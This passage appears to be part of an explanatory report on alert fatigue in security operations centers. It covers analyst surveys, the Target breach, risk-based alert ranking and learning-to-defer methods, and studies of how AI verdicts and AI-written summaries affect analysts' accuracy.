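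Analysts in security operations centers report many false alarms but do not always make a habit of ignoring them. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 practitioners agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. One analyst they interviewed said 99% of alarms were false positives but added that "we still have to look at them". Another described a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". Each sale triggered a rule meant to detect database attacks, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The center could not turn the rule off, since it might also catch a real attack.

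Some pressures lead analysts to escalate too much. Interviewees at companies that monitor other organizations' networks said that analysts reported doubtful alarms to customers as a precaution, partly to avoid looking incompetent. A participant also told Layman and Roden about escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. The interviews show how analysts see their work, but Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how many attacks anyone missed. Managers also chose many of the participants, so their views may not be typical.

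### Alerts that nobody opens

Even an attentive analyst who trusts the alerts cannot recognize an attack in one that nobody opens. Surveys suggest that unopened alerts are common, but the surveys rely on respondents' own estimates, and most come from companies that sell a remedy.

Two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, according to the 2025 SOC survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization (cited in Fuchs, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, 2026). Fuchs's paper, which was sponsored by the security company TandemTrace, also reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that organizations investigate only 37% of their alerts, based on a survey sponsored by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. Vendor data in The Hacker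 News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) put the unreviewed share at about 60%.

Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor survey, gives a much lower average of 28%, with a median of 22%. The figures may differ partly because a center can count an alert closed by software as either investigated or not. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that Prophet's 250 respondents blamed a lack of time or staff.

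That explanation is plausible because analysts don't have time to investigate every alert. Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 analysts working eight hours without a break, as the SANS Institute notes in its summary of Fuchs's paper. A typical SOC has about ten full-time staff, according to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). If all ten spent eight hours a day on triage alone, each alert would get about 64 seconds. Respondents to Prophet's survey estimated that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, which would limit an analyst to about six a day.

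In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious. This is the closest these surveys come to linking workload with missed attacks, but it relies on memory and hindsight. It also doesn't measure how often alerts are missed, because a center that handles a million alerts a year could answer yes after a single case.

False positives are the leading operational burden in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025). In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which draws on 444 practitioners, the most common top challenge is a lack of skilled staff, though only 14% chose it. A tool that closes harmless alerts can help with either problem, but a security operations center short of experienced investigators will still struggle with the difficult alerts that remain.

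### Three measures of alert fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues proposed three measures in May 2026 that would let a center track alert fatigue without relying on complaints:

- The false positive rate is the number of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, divided by all harmless alerts.
- The uninvestigated rate is the number of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, divided by all alerts.
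- The decline in decision quality is Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(0) is analysts' accuracy at the start of a shift and Q(t) is their accuracy after time t.

Under their definition, alert fatigue begins when any one of these exceeds a limit the center sets for itself. A center that leaves half its alerts unopened could have alert fatigue even if its analysts are rested and accurate. The three numbers are more useful separately, because a center with a high uninvestigated rate needs fewer alerts or more staff, while a decline during the shift may mean that analysts need breaks or a change of task.

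The first measure, the false positive rate, measures analysts' mistakes, although vendors usually apply the term to a detection tool. It doesn't measure how noisy the tool is, and an analyst who dismisses every alert gets the best possible score, zero.

The third is an accuracy figure, which can hide missed attacks when attacks are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack and analysts' recognition of attacks falls from 80% to 40% during a shift, their overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. A center should therefore track recognition of attacks separately. It also needs to know the correct answer for each alert it scores, which is difficult for alerts that analysts closed. Staging attacks throughout the shift would solve both problems.

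### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting is meant to reduce the queue by judging alerts together. Each alert adds to a risk score for the user or machine involved, and an analyst gets a case only when the score passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be too minor to investigate, but all three on one computer in a day may indicate malware that is stealing data. The method dates from 2018 and is popular among Splunk users, some of whom report large reductions in alerts.

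*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, September 2026) is the first published systematic test of the method. The researchers replaced the method's threshold with a ranking, so that analysts can work down the list until they run out of time. An alert's score depends on its severity, how many alerts occur close together on the same machine, how many different rules those alerts come from, how rare that type of alert is, and how irregularly it occurs.

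They tested the ranking on each of eight sets of alerts, using the other seven to set the weights of its five parts. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so ranking by chance would score 0.5. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. The most useful single part was the number of different rules triggered within an hour, at 0.87.

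The gain was large in the two datasets where attacks were rarest. In the first, 44 of 9,186 alerts were related to attacks. An analyst who read only the top 10% would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been ranked by severity. In the second, 51 of 1,819 alerts were related to attacks, and the analyst would have seen 50 instead of about eight. In the first dataset, attack-related alerts would have made up 4.7% of what the analyst read, compared with 0.5% of all alerts, which should also make them easier to notice.

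But the best version scores each alert using the alerts before and after it, so with a one-hour window, analysts have to wait 30 minutes for the score. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts to make scores available immediately, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. On one dataset, the result fell from nearly perfect to 0.60. They call this drop manageable, but it removes most of the average gain for any center that cannot wait half an hour.

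Even with the delay, the combined score was slightly worse than severity on two of the eight datasets. An attacker could also lower the score by leaving long gaps between steps. Only one dataset contains normal activity from a real company. Six of the eight datasets form three pairs, each recorded during a single attack, so the eight tests are not fully independent.

No analysts took part in the study, so it shows that risk-based alerting can improve an alert queue but not whether it reduces fatigue. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who distrust the ranking might still check the lowest-ranked alerts, which would use up the time the ranking saved.

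### The Target breach and missed attacks in working centers

In 2013, attackers broke into the retailer Target's network and installed malware to steal customers' card data. Months earlier, Target had bought a $1.6 million malware-detection tool from the security company FireEye. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the tool detected the malware and Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm. Staff there escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had disabled that function.

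The analysts in Bangalore found the alarm and passed it on, so fading attention and the rarity of attacks explain little about the first step of the breach, even though it is commonly cited as an example of an alert lost among noise. The Minneapolis team may have had too many other alerts, but this account gives no figures for its workload. Distrust is a more plausible explanation, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been skeptical of the alarm. A poor handover or unclear responsibility between the two sites would explain the inaction just as well.

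False alarms may also have contributed at Target even if no analyst was tired. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automated responses that could disrupt the business, because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. If Target avoided automated responses for the same reason, it had given up a safeguard before the alarm arrived.

The case shows that a correct escalation can fail, but not how often fatigue is the cause. The laboratory experiments are good evidence that people miss more targets when the targets are rare or arrive quickly, and the surveys suggest that many centers cannot open all their alerts. None of this work measured whether analysts in working centers miss more attacks as their workload grows. Fatigue probably causes some missed attacks in those centers, but the share is unknown.

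Real attacks are too rare to settle the question. The 115 million alerts that Yang and colleagues collected covered only 11 successful attacks. A center, or several together, could place staged attacks at random in busy and quiet shifts and compare the share that analysts recognize in each. Reliably detecting a drop in recognition from 80% to 70% would take about 300 staged attacks in each kind of shift.

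## Choosing which alerts analysts see when time is short

Analysts in a working SOC recognize some attacks much better than others, and they run out of time. The cost formula did not account for either limit.

### Deferring to whoever would decide better

To defer is to hand a decision to a person because that person will probably decide better, all costs counted. In learning to defer, a developer trains two functions. A classifier h gives a verdict on each alert x, and a rejector r determines whether that verdict stands or the alert goes to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set the goal of minimizing the loss of the whole system, which with a fixed cost for asking the person is

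expected loss = E[(1 − r(x)) × loss(h(x), y) + r(x) × (loss(m, y) + c)]

where y is the correct answer, m is the person's answer, c is the cost of asking, and r(x) is 1 if the tool defers and 0 if it does not. The best rule defers an alert when the person's expected loss, including c, is lower than the classifier's.

A tool that abstains whenever its confidence is low ignores whether the analyst would do better. Suppose two alerts each have a 0.2% chance of being an attack. At the invented prices used earlier ($25 for a review and $50,000 for a missed attack), closing either one has an expected cost of $100. The first is a sign-in alert. Analysts recognize 80% of such attacks, so escalating it has an expected cost of $45 ($25 for the review and $20 for the chance that the analyst misses an attack). The second is an alert about a disguised script. The analyst on duty recognizes only 20% of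 these attacks, so escalating it has an expected cost of $105. A deferral rule sends only the first alert to this analyst, while a confidence threshold treats both the same way. The second calls for a specialist or more evidence, if either is available.

*Predict Responsibly*, which introduced learning to defer, gives a medical example. A model whose predictions are uncertain for melanomas without pigment should still classify them itself if the doctor is even worse at spotting them.

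Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier and the rejector together. In their example, the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier is too simple to handle both. If it is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and separates neither, but training it with the rejector allows it to be fitted to the smaller group while the person handles the larger one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out a theoretical weakness in their training method, which may not find a classifier and rejector that make no errors together even when such a pair is available.

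Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly leaves the classifier weakest on the cases it usually defers. It then performs badly when fewer people are available and it has to judge those cases itself. This could easily happen in a SOC at night or during a surge of alerts. A SOC is probably safer training its classifier on every kind of alert and fitting the deferral rule separately.

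Either approach needs past alerts with both the analyst's decision and the correct answer, but a SOC often has only the decision. If it treats that decision as correct, its analysts appear never to make mistakes, and the deferral rule turns back into abstention with a fixed penalty. Staged attacks can supply the missing correct answers.

### Ranking by loss avoided per minute

When time is short, each review uses minutes that another alert could have had. Let t be the number of minutes a review takes. With p, d and L as before (the probability of an attack, the chance that the analyst recognizes it and the loss if nobody does), the review avoids an expected loss of pdL. Analysts should therefore work through the queue in order of

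pdL / t

For three invented alerts, with d at 0.8, the ranking is:

| Alert | p | L | Minutes | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a test laptop | 30% | $5,000 | 10 | $1,200 | $120 |
| Foreign sign-in | 2% | $50,000 | 10 | $800 | $80 |
| Odd query on the payroll server | 0.1% | $5 million | 60 | $4,000 | $67 |

Reviewing the payroll alert avoids the most loss, but the alert ranks last because the hour it takes could go to six shorter reviews. If these were the only alerts and the analyst had one hour, the payroll alert would be the right choice, since reviewing the other two would avoid only $2,000 in total. The ranking works best when each review takes a small part of the available time. Its selection can fall short of the best one by at most the loss avoided by reviewing the first alert that doesn't fit in the available time.

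The loss avoided per minute on the last alert that fits is the cut-off, v. An alert gets a review only if

p > vt / (dL)

Suppose v is $40 a minute, a review takes ten minutes and dL is $40,000. The threshold is then 1%, which is 16 times the 0.0625% that applied when time was unlimited and v was the price of analyst time, $2.50 a minute.

Alerts between 0.0625% and 1% are worth reviewing, but analysts don't have time for them. The tool should record them as unreviewed, because a full queue is not evidence that they are harmless. The cut-off also helps with staffing decisions. If another minute of analyst time costs $2.50 and would avoid nearly $40 in losses, the center should hire more analysts.

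### More reviews can catch fewer attacks

The ranking formula treats d as fixed, but analysts may recognize fewer attacks when they hurry. Suppose two analysts have 960 minutes between them. If they review the top 96 alerts, they can spend ten minutes on each. Those alerts include nine attacks, and the analysts recognize 80% of them, or 7.2 on average. If they review the top 150 instead, they can spend only 6.4 minutes on each. The longer list includes all ten attacks, but if the analysts recognize only 60% of them, that is six on average.

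Each of the 54 extra alerts looks worth reviewing by itself, because one in 54 (1.9%) is an attack, well above the 1% threshold. The extra reviews do harm by leaving less time for the first 96 alerts. To break even, the analysts would have to recognize 72% of attacks at the faster pace.

These detection rates are invented, and the size of any real drop is unknown. Even so, a center should decide how long a proper review takes before deciding how many alerts to escalate.

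### L2DHF and its perfect analyst

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a deferral system for SOC alerts called L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback). It gives each alert one of five priorities, from "critical" to "normal", where "normal" means no threat. It has three parts:

1. The predictor, a combination of four classifiers, gives the alert an initial priority.
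2. A store holds alerts that an analyst has already checked. If a new alert matches one of them, the system reuses the analyst's priority and the alert goes no further.
3. The deferral agent, a neural network, either accepts the predictor's priority or sends the alert to the analyst. It bases this choice on the predictor's priority and on how closely the alert resembles those in the store.

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more points. It gains nine points for deferring a critical alert that the predictor mislabeled, and between one and seven for deferring a less severe one. It loses five points for deferring when the predictor was right, and accepting the predictor's priority always earns zero. For a critical alert considered by itself, deferring raises the agent's expected score only if the predictor has more than about a 36% chance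 (5/14) of being wrong. That threshold is high if the likely mistake is labeling a critical alert normal. A center can change the points, but it would need to base them on its own costs.

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour, drawn from two public traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. A critical alert took 4.5 minutes to review and a normal one took one minute. They compared L2DHF with the predictor alone and with a simple confidence rule that deferred an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

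| Result for critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority, predictor alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Correct priority, confidence rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Correct priority, L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share that L2DHF's deferral stage processed | 99.7% | 63% |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 covers only the 348 critical alerts that the deferral stage processed within the analyst's limited time. The other 205 kept the predictor's priority. Across both groups, about 86% of critical alerts ended up with the correct priority, still far better than the confidence rule's figure of about 60%.

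The paper's introduction also reports 37% fewer deferrals on UNSW-NB15 "compared to baseline approaches". In the detailed results, the 37% is a drop over time in L2DHF's own deferrals, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 an hour in the last 500. The confidence rule deferred fewer alerts than L2DHF on that dataset but was less accurate.

The experiment used the dataset's own labels in place of a human analyst, so the feedback was always correct, unaffected by fatigue and available around the clock for 12 weeks. It therefore can't show whether L2DHF learns which alerts people judge badly, which is the main reason to prefer learning to defer over abstention. It also doesn't show how the agent would learn from mistaken feedback. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer could not be revised once stored. The system would then apply it to every matching alert.

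Some of the gain may also come from simpler features of L2DHF, which sorts alerts by predicted priority before the deferral stage so that the analyst's time goes to severe alerts first. The paper describes this sorting only for L2DHF, and under the confidence rule, more of the analyst's time went to normal alerts. A fair test of the learning would give both methods the same sorting and the same store of past answers.

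### Several analysts with different strengths

Most centers have several analysts, and a rule that always picks the best one would send that person every alert. Alves and colleagues avoid this by using three components. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and training it requires only one analyst's decision per past case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, limiting how many each analyst receives. A manager can change these limits for each shift without retraining either model.

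Alves and colleagues tested the method on bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts whose errors depended on the details of each case. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per 100 cases was 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier deferral method and 3.4 with the new method. Random assignment achieved about half of the new method's improvement over the classifier alone, so much of the benefit came from simply involving people.

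The method had the most trouble predicting analysts' errors when a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, the largest ratio in the tests. At that ratio, its estimates of who would be right were worse than chance. It clearly beat random assignment in one of the two scenarios with this ratio but did no better than random in the other. Cost ratios in a SOC can be much larger. In the worked example, a missed attack costs 2,000 times as much as a review. A SOC would also have to limit the minutes analysts spend rather than the number of cases they review, because some alerts take much longer than others.

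Assigning cases by skill can also make the best analyst look worse, because that person gets the hardest ones. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving everyone some randomly chosen cases. A SOC could use these to compare its analysts fairly and update its estimates of d, if it can establish the correct answers.

### When neither the tool nor the analyst can decide

Deferral assumes that somebody can settle the case. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A2C*, add a third option for alerts that neither the tool nor the analyst can judge alone. Their framework has three modes:

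- In automated mode, the tool decides on alerts that resemble its training data.
- In augmented mode, an analyst decides on unfamiliar alerts, with the tool's probabilities and other context as support.
- In collaborative mode, the analyst directs further searches and the tool runs them and suggests others, until the analyst reaches a decision.

The third mode, collaboration, is a sensible use of the evidence-gathering agents described earlier, but the tests are weak evidence of how well it works because the results mostly reflect assumed success rates. Tariq and colleagues trained a classifier on five kinds of attack from a 1999 network dataset and tested it on those and 17 others. Its score (a combination of precision and detection rate) was 33% alone and 35% with deferral to a simulated expert. Adding collaboration raised the score to 96% if it was assumed to solve every remaining case,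 and to 66% if it was assumed to solve half.

In a smaller test without human analysts, instances of GPT-4 simulated both the tool and analysts with different levels of experience. The best pairs scored 85.7% on seven attacks, identifying five correctly and earning half credit for advising caution on the other two.

### What clicks on a ranked queue measure

Microsoft has tested a ranking system on working queues. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the system, which tens of thousands of organizations use in Microsoft Defender. It ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, by how urgently they need investigation. It does not judge whether they are real attacks. Each incident gets a score based on its features, such as the rule that fired, the attack technique or the involvement of an important server:

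score = sum over features of w × log((N + 1) / (n + 1)) × s

N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days, and n is the number of those with the feature, so rare features count for more. Security researchers can set the weight w between 0.1 and 2. The last factor, s, grows as a feature repeats but soon levels off. In an incident of average length, s is 1 for a feature that appears once and 2.5 for one that appears ten times.

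Experts reviewed the queues of 1,000 organizations without seeing the system's scores and picked the incidents that most needed attention. On average, 9.3 of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 5.2 for ranking by severity and 1.4 for ranking by time. This is good evidence that the system reproduces expert judgment. But adding the researchers' weights to a standard ranking formula raised its overlap with the experts' picks from 7.9 to 9.0, so part of the agreement may reflect views that the reviewers share with the people who set the weights.

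Freitas and colleagues also examined what analysts clicked on in 473,000 daily queues. They compared the system's top ten incidents with the ten that a severity ranking would have put first. Analysts opened alert details for 5.8% more of the system's picks and viewed details 17.5% more often. The two lists shared about 80% of their incidents. Where they differed, analysts were 56% more likely to click on the system's picks.

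However, analysts saw only the system's ranking, not the reconstructed severity ranking, so incidents that ranked high only by severity had appeared lower on their screens. People tend to click on what is at the top, and this alone could produce the difference. Clicks also don't show whether an incident was an attack, and a confusing false alarm may attract more clicks than an obvious intrusion. Freitas and colleagues warn that the data do not measure analysts' productivity or the value of the incidents.

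Microsoft could settle the question by randomly assigning some queues to each ranking and comparing how many real or staged attacks analysts confirm and how quickly.

### Deliberate floods of alerts

An attacker can exploit limited analyst time by setting off many harmless alerts to hide a real attack among them. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack and models its effect on a control-room operator. In the model, new alerts raise the operator's stress. A little stress improves performance, but too much reduces it. New alerts can also lead the operator to leave a review unfinished.

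Their proposed defense temporarily makes some new alerts less noticeable, for instance by muting their sound, so that the operator can finish the current review. Suppose alerts arrive at random, with an average of k arriving in the time a review takes, and the operator switches to every new alert that isn't muted. If the system mutes the next m alerts, the chance of having enough time to finish is

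sum from n = 0 to m of e^(−k) × k^n / n!

When k is 2, the operator has enough time in 14% of reviews if the system mutes nothing, 68% if it mutes two alerts and 95% if it mutes four. But the muted alerts wait longer, and one of them may be the real attack. Huang and Zhu therefore use reinforcement learning to choose m for each type of alert. In their simulations, this reduced the risk from such floods by as much as 20%. The simulated reviews took 20 seconds or less on average and no people took part, so this reduction may not carry over to SOC investigations that last many minutes.

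In the formula, k is the arrival rate multiplied by the review time. Halving the review time therefore offsets a doubling of the alert rate. A tool that attaches clear evidence to each escalation makes the center harder to overwhelm.

A flood of decoy alerts is also a problem for ranking by loss avoided. If a center can review 96 alerts a day and 200 decoys rank above the real attack, no analyst reaches the attack. Grouping alerts with the same apparent cause into one case would reduce the decoys to a few reviews, although the tool should still pick out any alert that differs from the rest of its group. Microsoft's formula partly does this within an incident, since repeated features add little to the score. Freitas and colleagues also watch for sudden changes in how common each feature is, because a flood could distort the rarity estimates used in the ranking.

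A center can also reserve some of its reviews for alerts unrelated to the surge. If it set aside 20 of the 96, the decoys could not use up all the day's reviews, and analysts would still have a chance of seeing an alert about an attack elsewhere in the network.

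## How analysts respond to AI verdicts

An analyst who opens the sign-in alert and first reads "likely harmless, approved VPN" knows the tool's opinion before seeing any evidence. That verdict may save time or correct a mistake, but it may also lead the analyst to make one. The chance d that an analyst recognizes a real attack therefore depends partly on the verdict the analyst sees first.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

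Overreliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI tool, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A security operations center has to look at both rates, because analysts can avoid underreliance entirely by accepting every verdict, or overreliance by ignoring every verdict.

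Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by isolating a healthy server that the tool flagged as compromised. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it.

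To measure reliance, researchers can ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe two measures that use both answers:

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept after wrong advice / all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

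Both measures would ideally equal 1. They exclude cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because those cases can't be used to measure reliance. A SOC cannot calculate either measure unless it records first answers. If an analyst closes an alert that the tool marked harmless, the log looks the same whether the analyst checked the evidence or simply accepted the verdict.

### Why the errors have to differ

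Suppose a tool misses 20% of attacks and an analyst then reviews everything the tool judged harmless. The share of attacks that both miss is

P(tool misses) × P(analyst misses, given that the tool missed)

If the tool and the analyst each miss 20% of attacks, independently of each other, together they miss 4%. If the analyst always accepts the tool's verdict, together they still miss 20%, and the review takes time and money without catching any more attacks.

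An analyst without automation bias can still repeat the tool's errors. If the log that would have revealed an intruder has expired, neither the tool nor the analyst can find the evidence. Hiding the tool's verdict from the analyst would not help in that case, but calling the employee might. Human review therefore protects a center only if reviewers are free to disagree and have some information or skill that the tool lacks.

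### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most direct measurement of a verdict's influence on security analysts comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the company's agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each analyst judged whether 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported were malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

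- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, and could read each verdict and a short explanation.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or explanations, and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a set of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono replaced some verdicts with wrong ones. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got a "not malicious" verdict with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts (four malicious and 19 harmless) and two with wrong verdicts (one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious"). In the trial,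 the agent therefore had a precision of 80% and caught 80% of malicious emails, close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

The Aware group learned in advance that "malicious" verdicts are right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. Analysts who completed the task in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They received four points for recognizing a malicious email and one point for recognizing a harmless one.

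The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict, which the Control group never saw:

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| "Malicious", planted error | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| "Not malicious", planted error | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

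When malicious emails were wrongly labeled "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the Control group. Correct "not malicious" verdicts also raised agreement, so each analyst raised about four fewer false alarms over the 19 harmless emails. But agreement rose at least as much when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. The verdicts made analysts more willing to call any email harmless, and there is no sign that analysts became better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

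Analysts with no other evidence can reasonably follow a verdict that is right 95% of the time, but these analysts also had the emails' contents, from which 83% of the Control group recognized the same malicious emails. A tool can make human review less valuable by displaying its verdict. In the cost formula, a fall in d from 0.83 to 0.54 raises the escalation threshold by about half.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the Control group did, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. By a rough calculation, the trial cannot rule out an increase of up to 25 percentage points in wrongly accepted "malicious" verdicts.

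The effect of wrong "not malicious" verdicts is clearer, although its size is uncertain. A similar calculation gives a range of about 12 to 46 points, and only ten different emails carried such a verdict. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the planted miss always came after the first five emails in the Aware group's queue but could appear anywhere in the Control group's. A comparison with the Blind group would separate the effects of verdict and order, but the published breakdown covers only the Aware and Control groups.

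### Closing the emails that the agent judged harmless

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts review only those it flags. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. The Aware group reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the protocol's results by combining the group's answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

Under this protocol, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. This figure assumes a perfect agent and the original set's rate of about 12% malicious emails. If the agent's precision falls to 80%, the ratio drops to 5.0. If the share of malicious emails also rises to 20%, the ratio drops to 3.1 because there are fewer harmless emails to hide. Using the Blind group for comparison, Bono attributes 78% to 87% of the gain to the shorter queue and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

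The protocol's productivity equals the agent's precision times the share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm, divided by the average minutes per flagged email. This formula omits the agent's miss rate, so an agent that flagged only half of all phishing emails would score as well as one that flagged them all, if precision and review times were the same.

Bono argues that reviewing the emails judged harmless would add little, since analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. But the Aware group still caught 54% of the planted misses, and the protocol would have left every one of them closed. For an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, the trial's figures imply:

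| Who reviews what | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|
| Analysts review everything, without the agent | 79% |
| Analysts review only what the agent flags | 70% |
| Analysts review everything and see the agent's verdicts | About 81% |

The last figure is calculated from the trial's results as 80% × 88% for flagged emails plus 20% × 54% for the rest. Reviewing the remaining emails would therefore catch another 11% of all malicious emails. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that the protocol falls four points short of the Control group, a difference that is not statistically significant. This does not show that the protocol is safe, because a trial of this size could easily miss a drop of several points. The paper gives three points as an example of an acceptable difference.

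The extra review is slow. The paper labels its review times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes. On that reading, the Aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. At that pace, reviewing the five flagged emails takes about 13 minutes and yields 3.5 confirmed attacks. Reviewing the other 20 takes about 37 minutes and yields an average of 0.54 confirmed attacks, along with nearly three false alarms. Analysts should therefore start with the flagged emails.

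The remaining emails can still be worth an analyst's time. At the $59 an hour that Casoria and colleagues estimated for a tier 1 analyst, catching each additional attack costs about $67, plus the cost of handling about five false alarms. That is worth paying if a missed phishing email costs a few hundred dollars or more on average. A center short of analysts may still have better uses for those 37 minutes.

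The case for the protocol is stronger if the agent misses fewer malicious emails. If it missed 1% of them, reviewing everything it closed would catch only about another 0.5%. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, but this is weak evidence of a low miss rate, since an agent that missed 20% would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

The trial may also overstate how useful human review is, because the errors were planted in emails that the agent had recognized as malicious. The malicious emails it really misses are probably more deceptive, and analysts might catch fewer than 54% of them. The trial lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether analysts become less careful after months with a tool that is usually right. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, so an independent trial with more emails and the agent's real errors would be valuable.

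### Whether expertise protects against automation bias

Some reviews suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The few that tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

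This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in difficulty and design. Wrong verdicts strongly influenced Bono's participants even though they were professionals doing a familiar kind of task with money at stake. But they did not know the organization whose emails they were judging, and they were paid partly for speed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When AI advice was wrong on the easier images, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of trials and the public in 18%, after adjusting for factors such as skill in practice rounds.

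Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. Someone who is close to guessing between two options has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for this gap in skill.

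The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of underreliance. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer.

### Editing an AI's work

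Analysts increasingly check model-written text as well as verdicts. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google with 18 security analysts and 50 past incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a short summary of each incident from the full record of the closed investigation. Analysts compared it with the summary a colleague had written at the time.

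Analysts preferred the human summary to the AI summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They pointed out factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and in the human summary in only 4%. In one case, the model described malware as blocked before it ran, although its first stage had run and only the second was blocked. In 35% of comparisons, analysts criticized the AI summary for missing important details, but in 41% they found it more complete than the human summary.

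The results were better when analysts edited the AI's draft summaries. They reported at least one factual correction in 59% of 75 drafts, and half of the drafts needed changes to at least 27% of the text. Two other analysts preferred the edited summaries to the originals in 77% of 150 comparisons.

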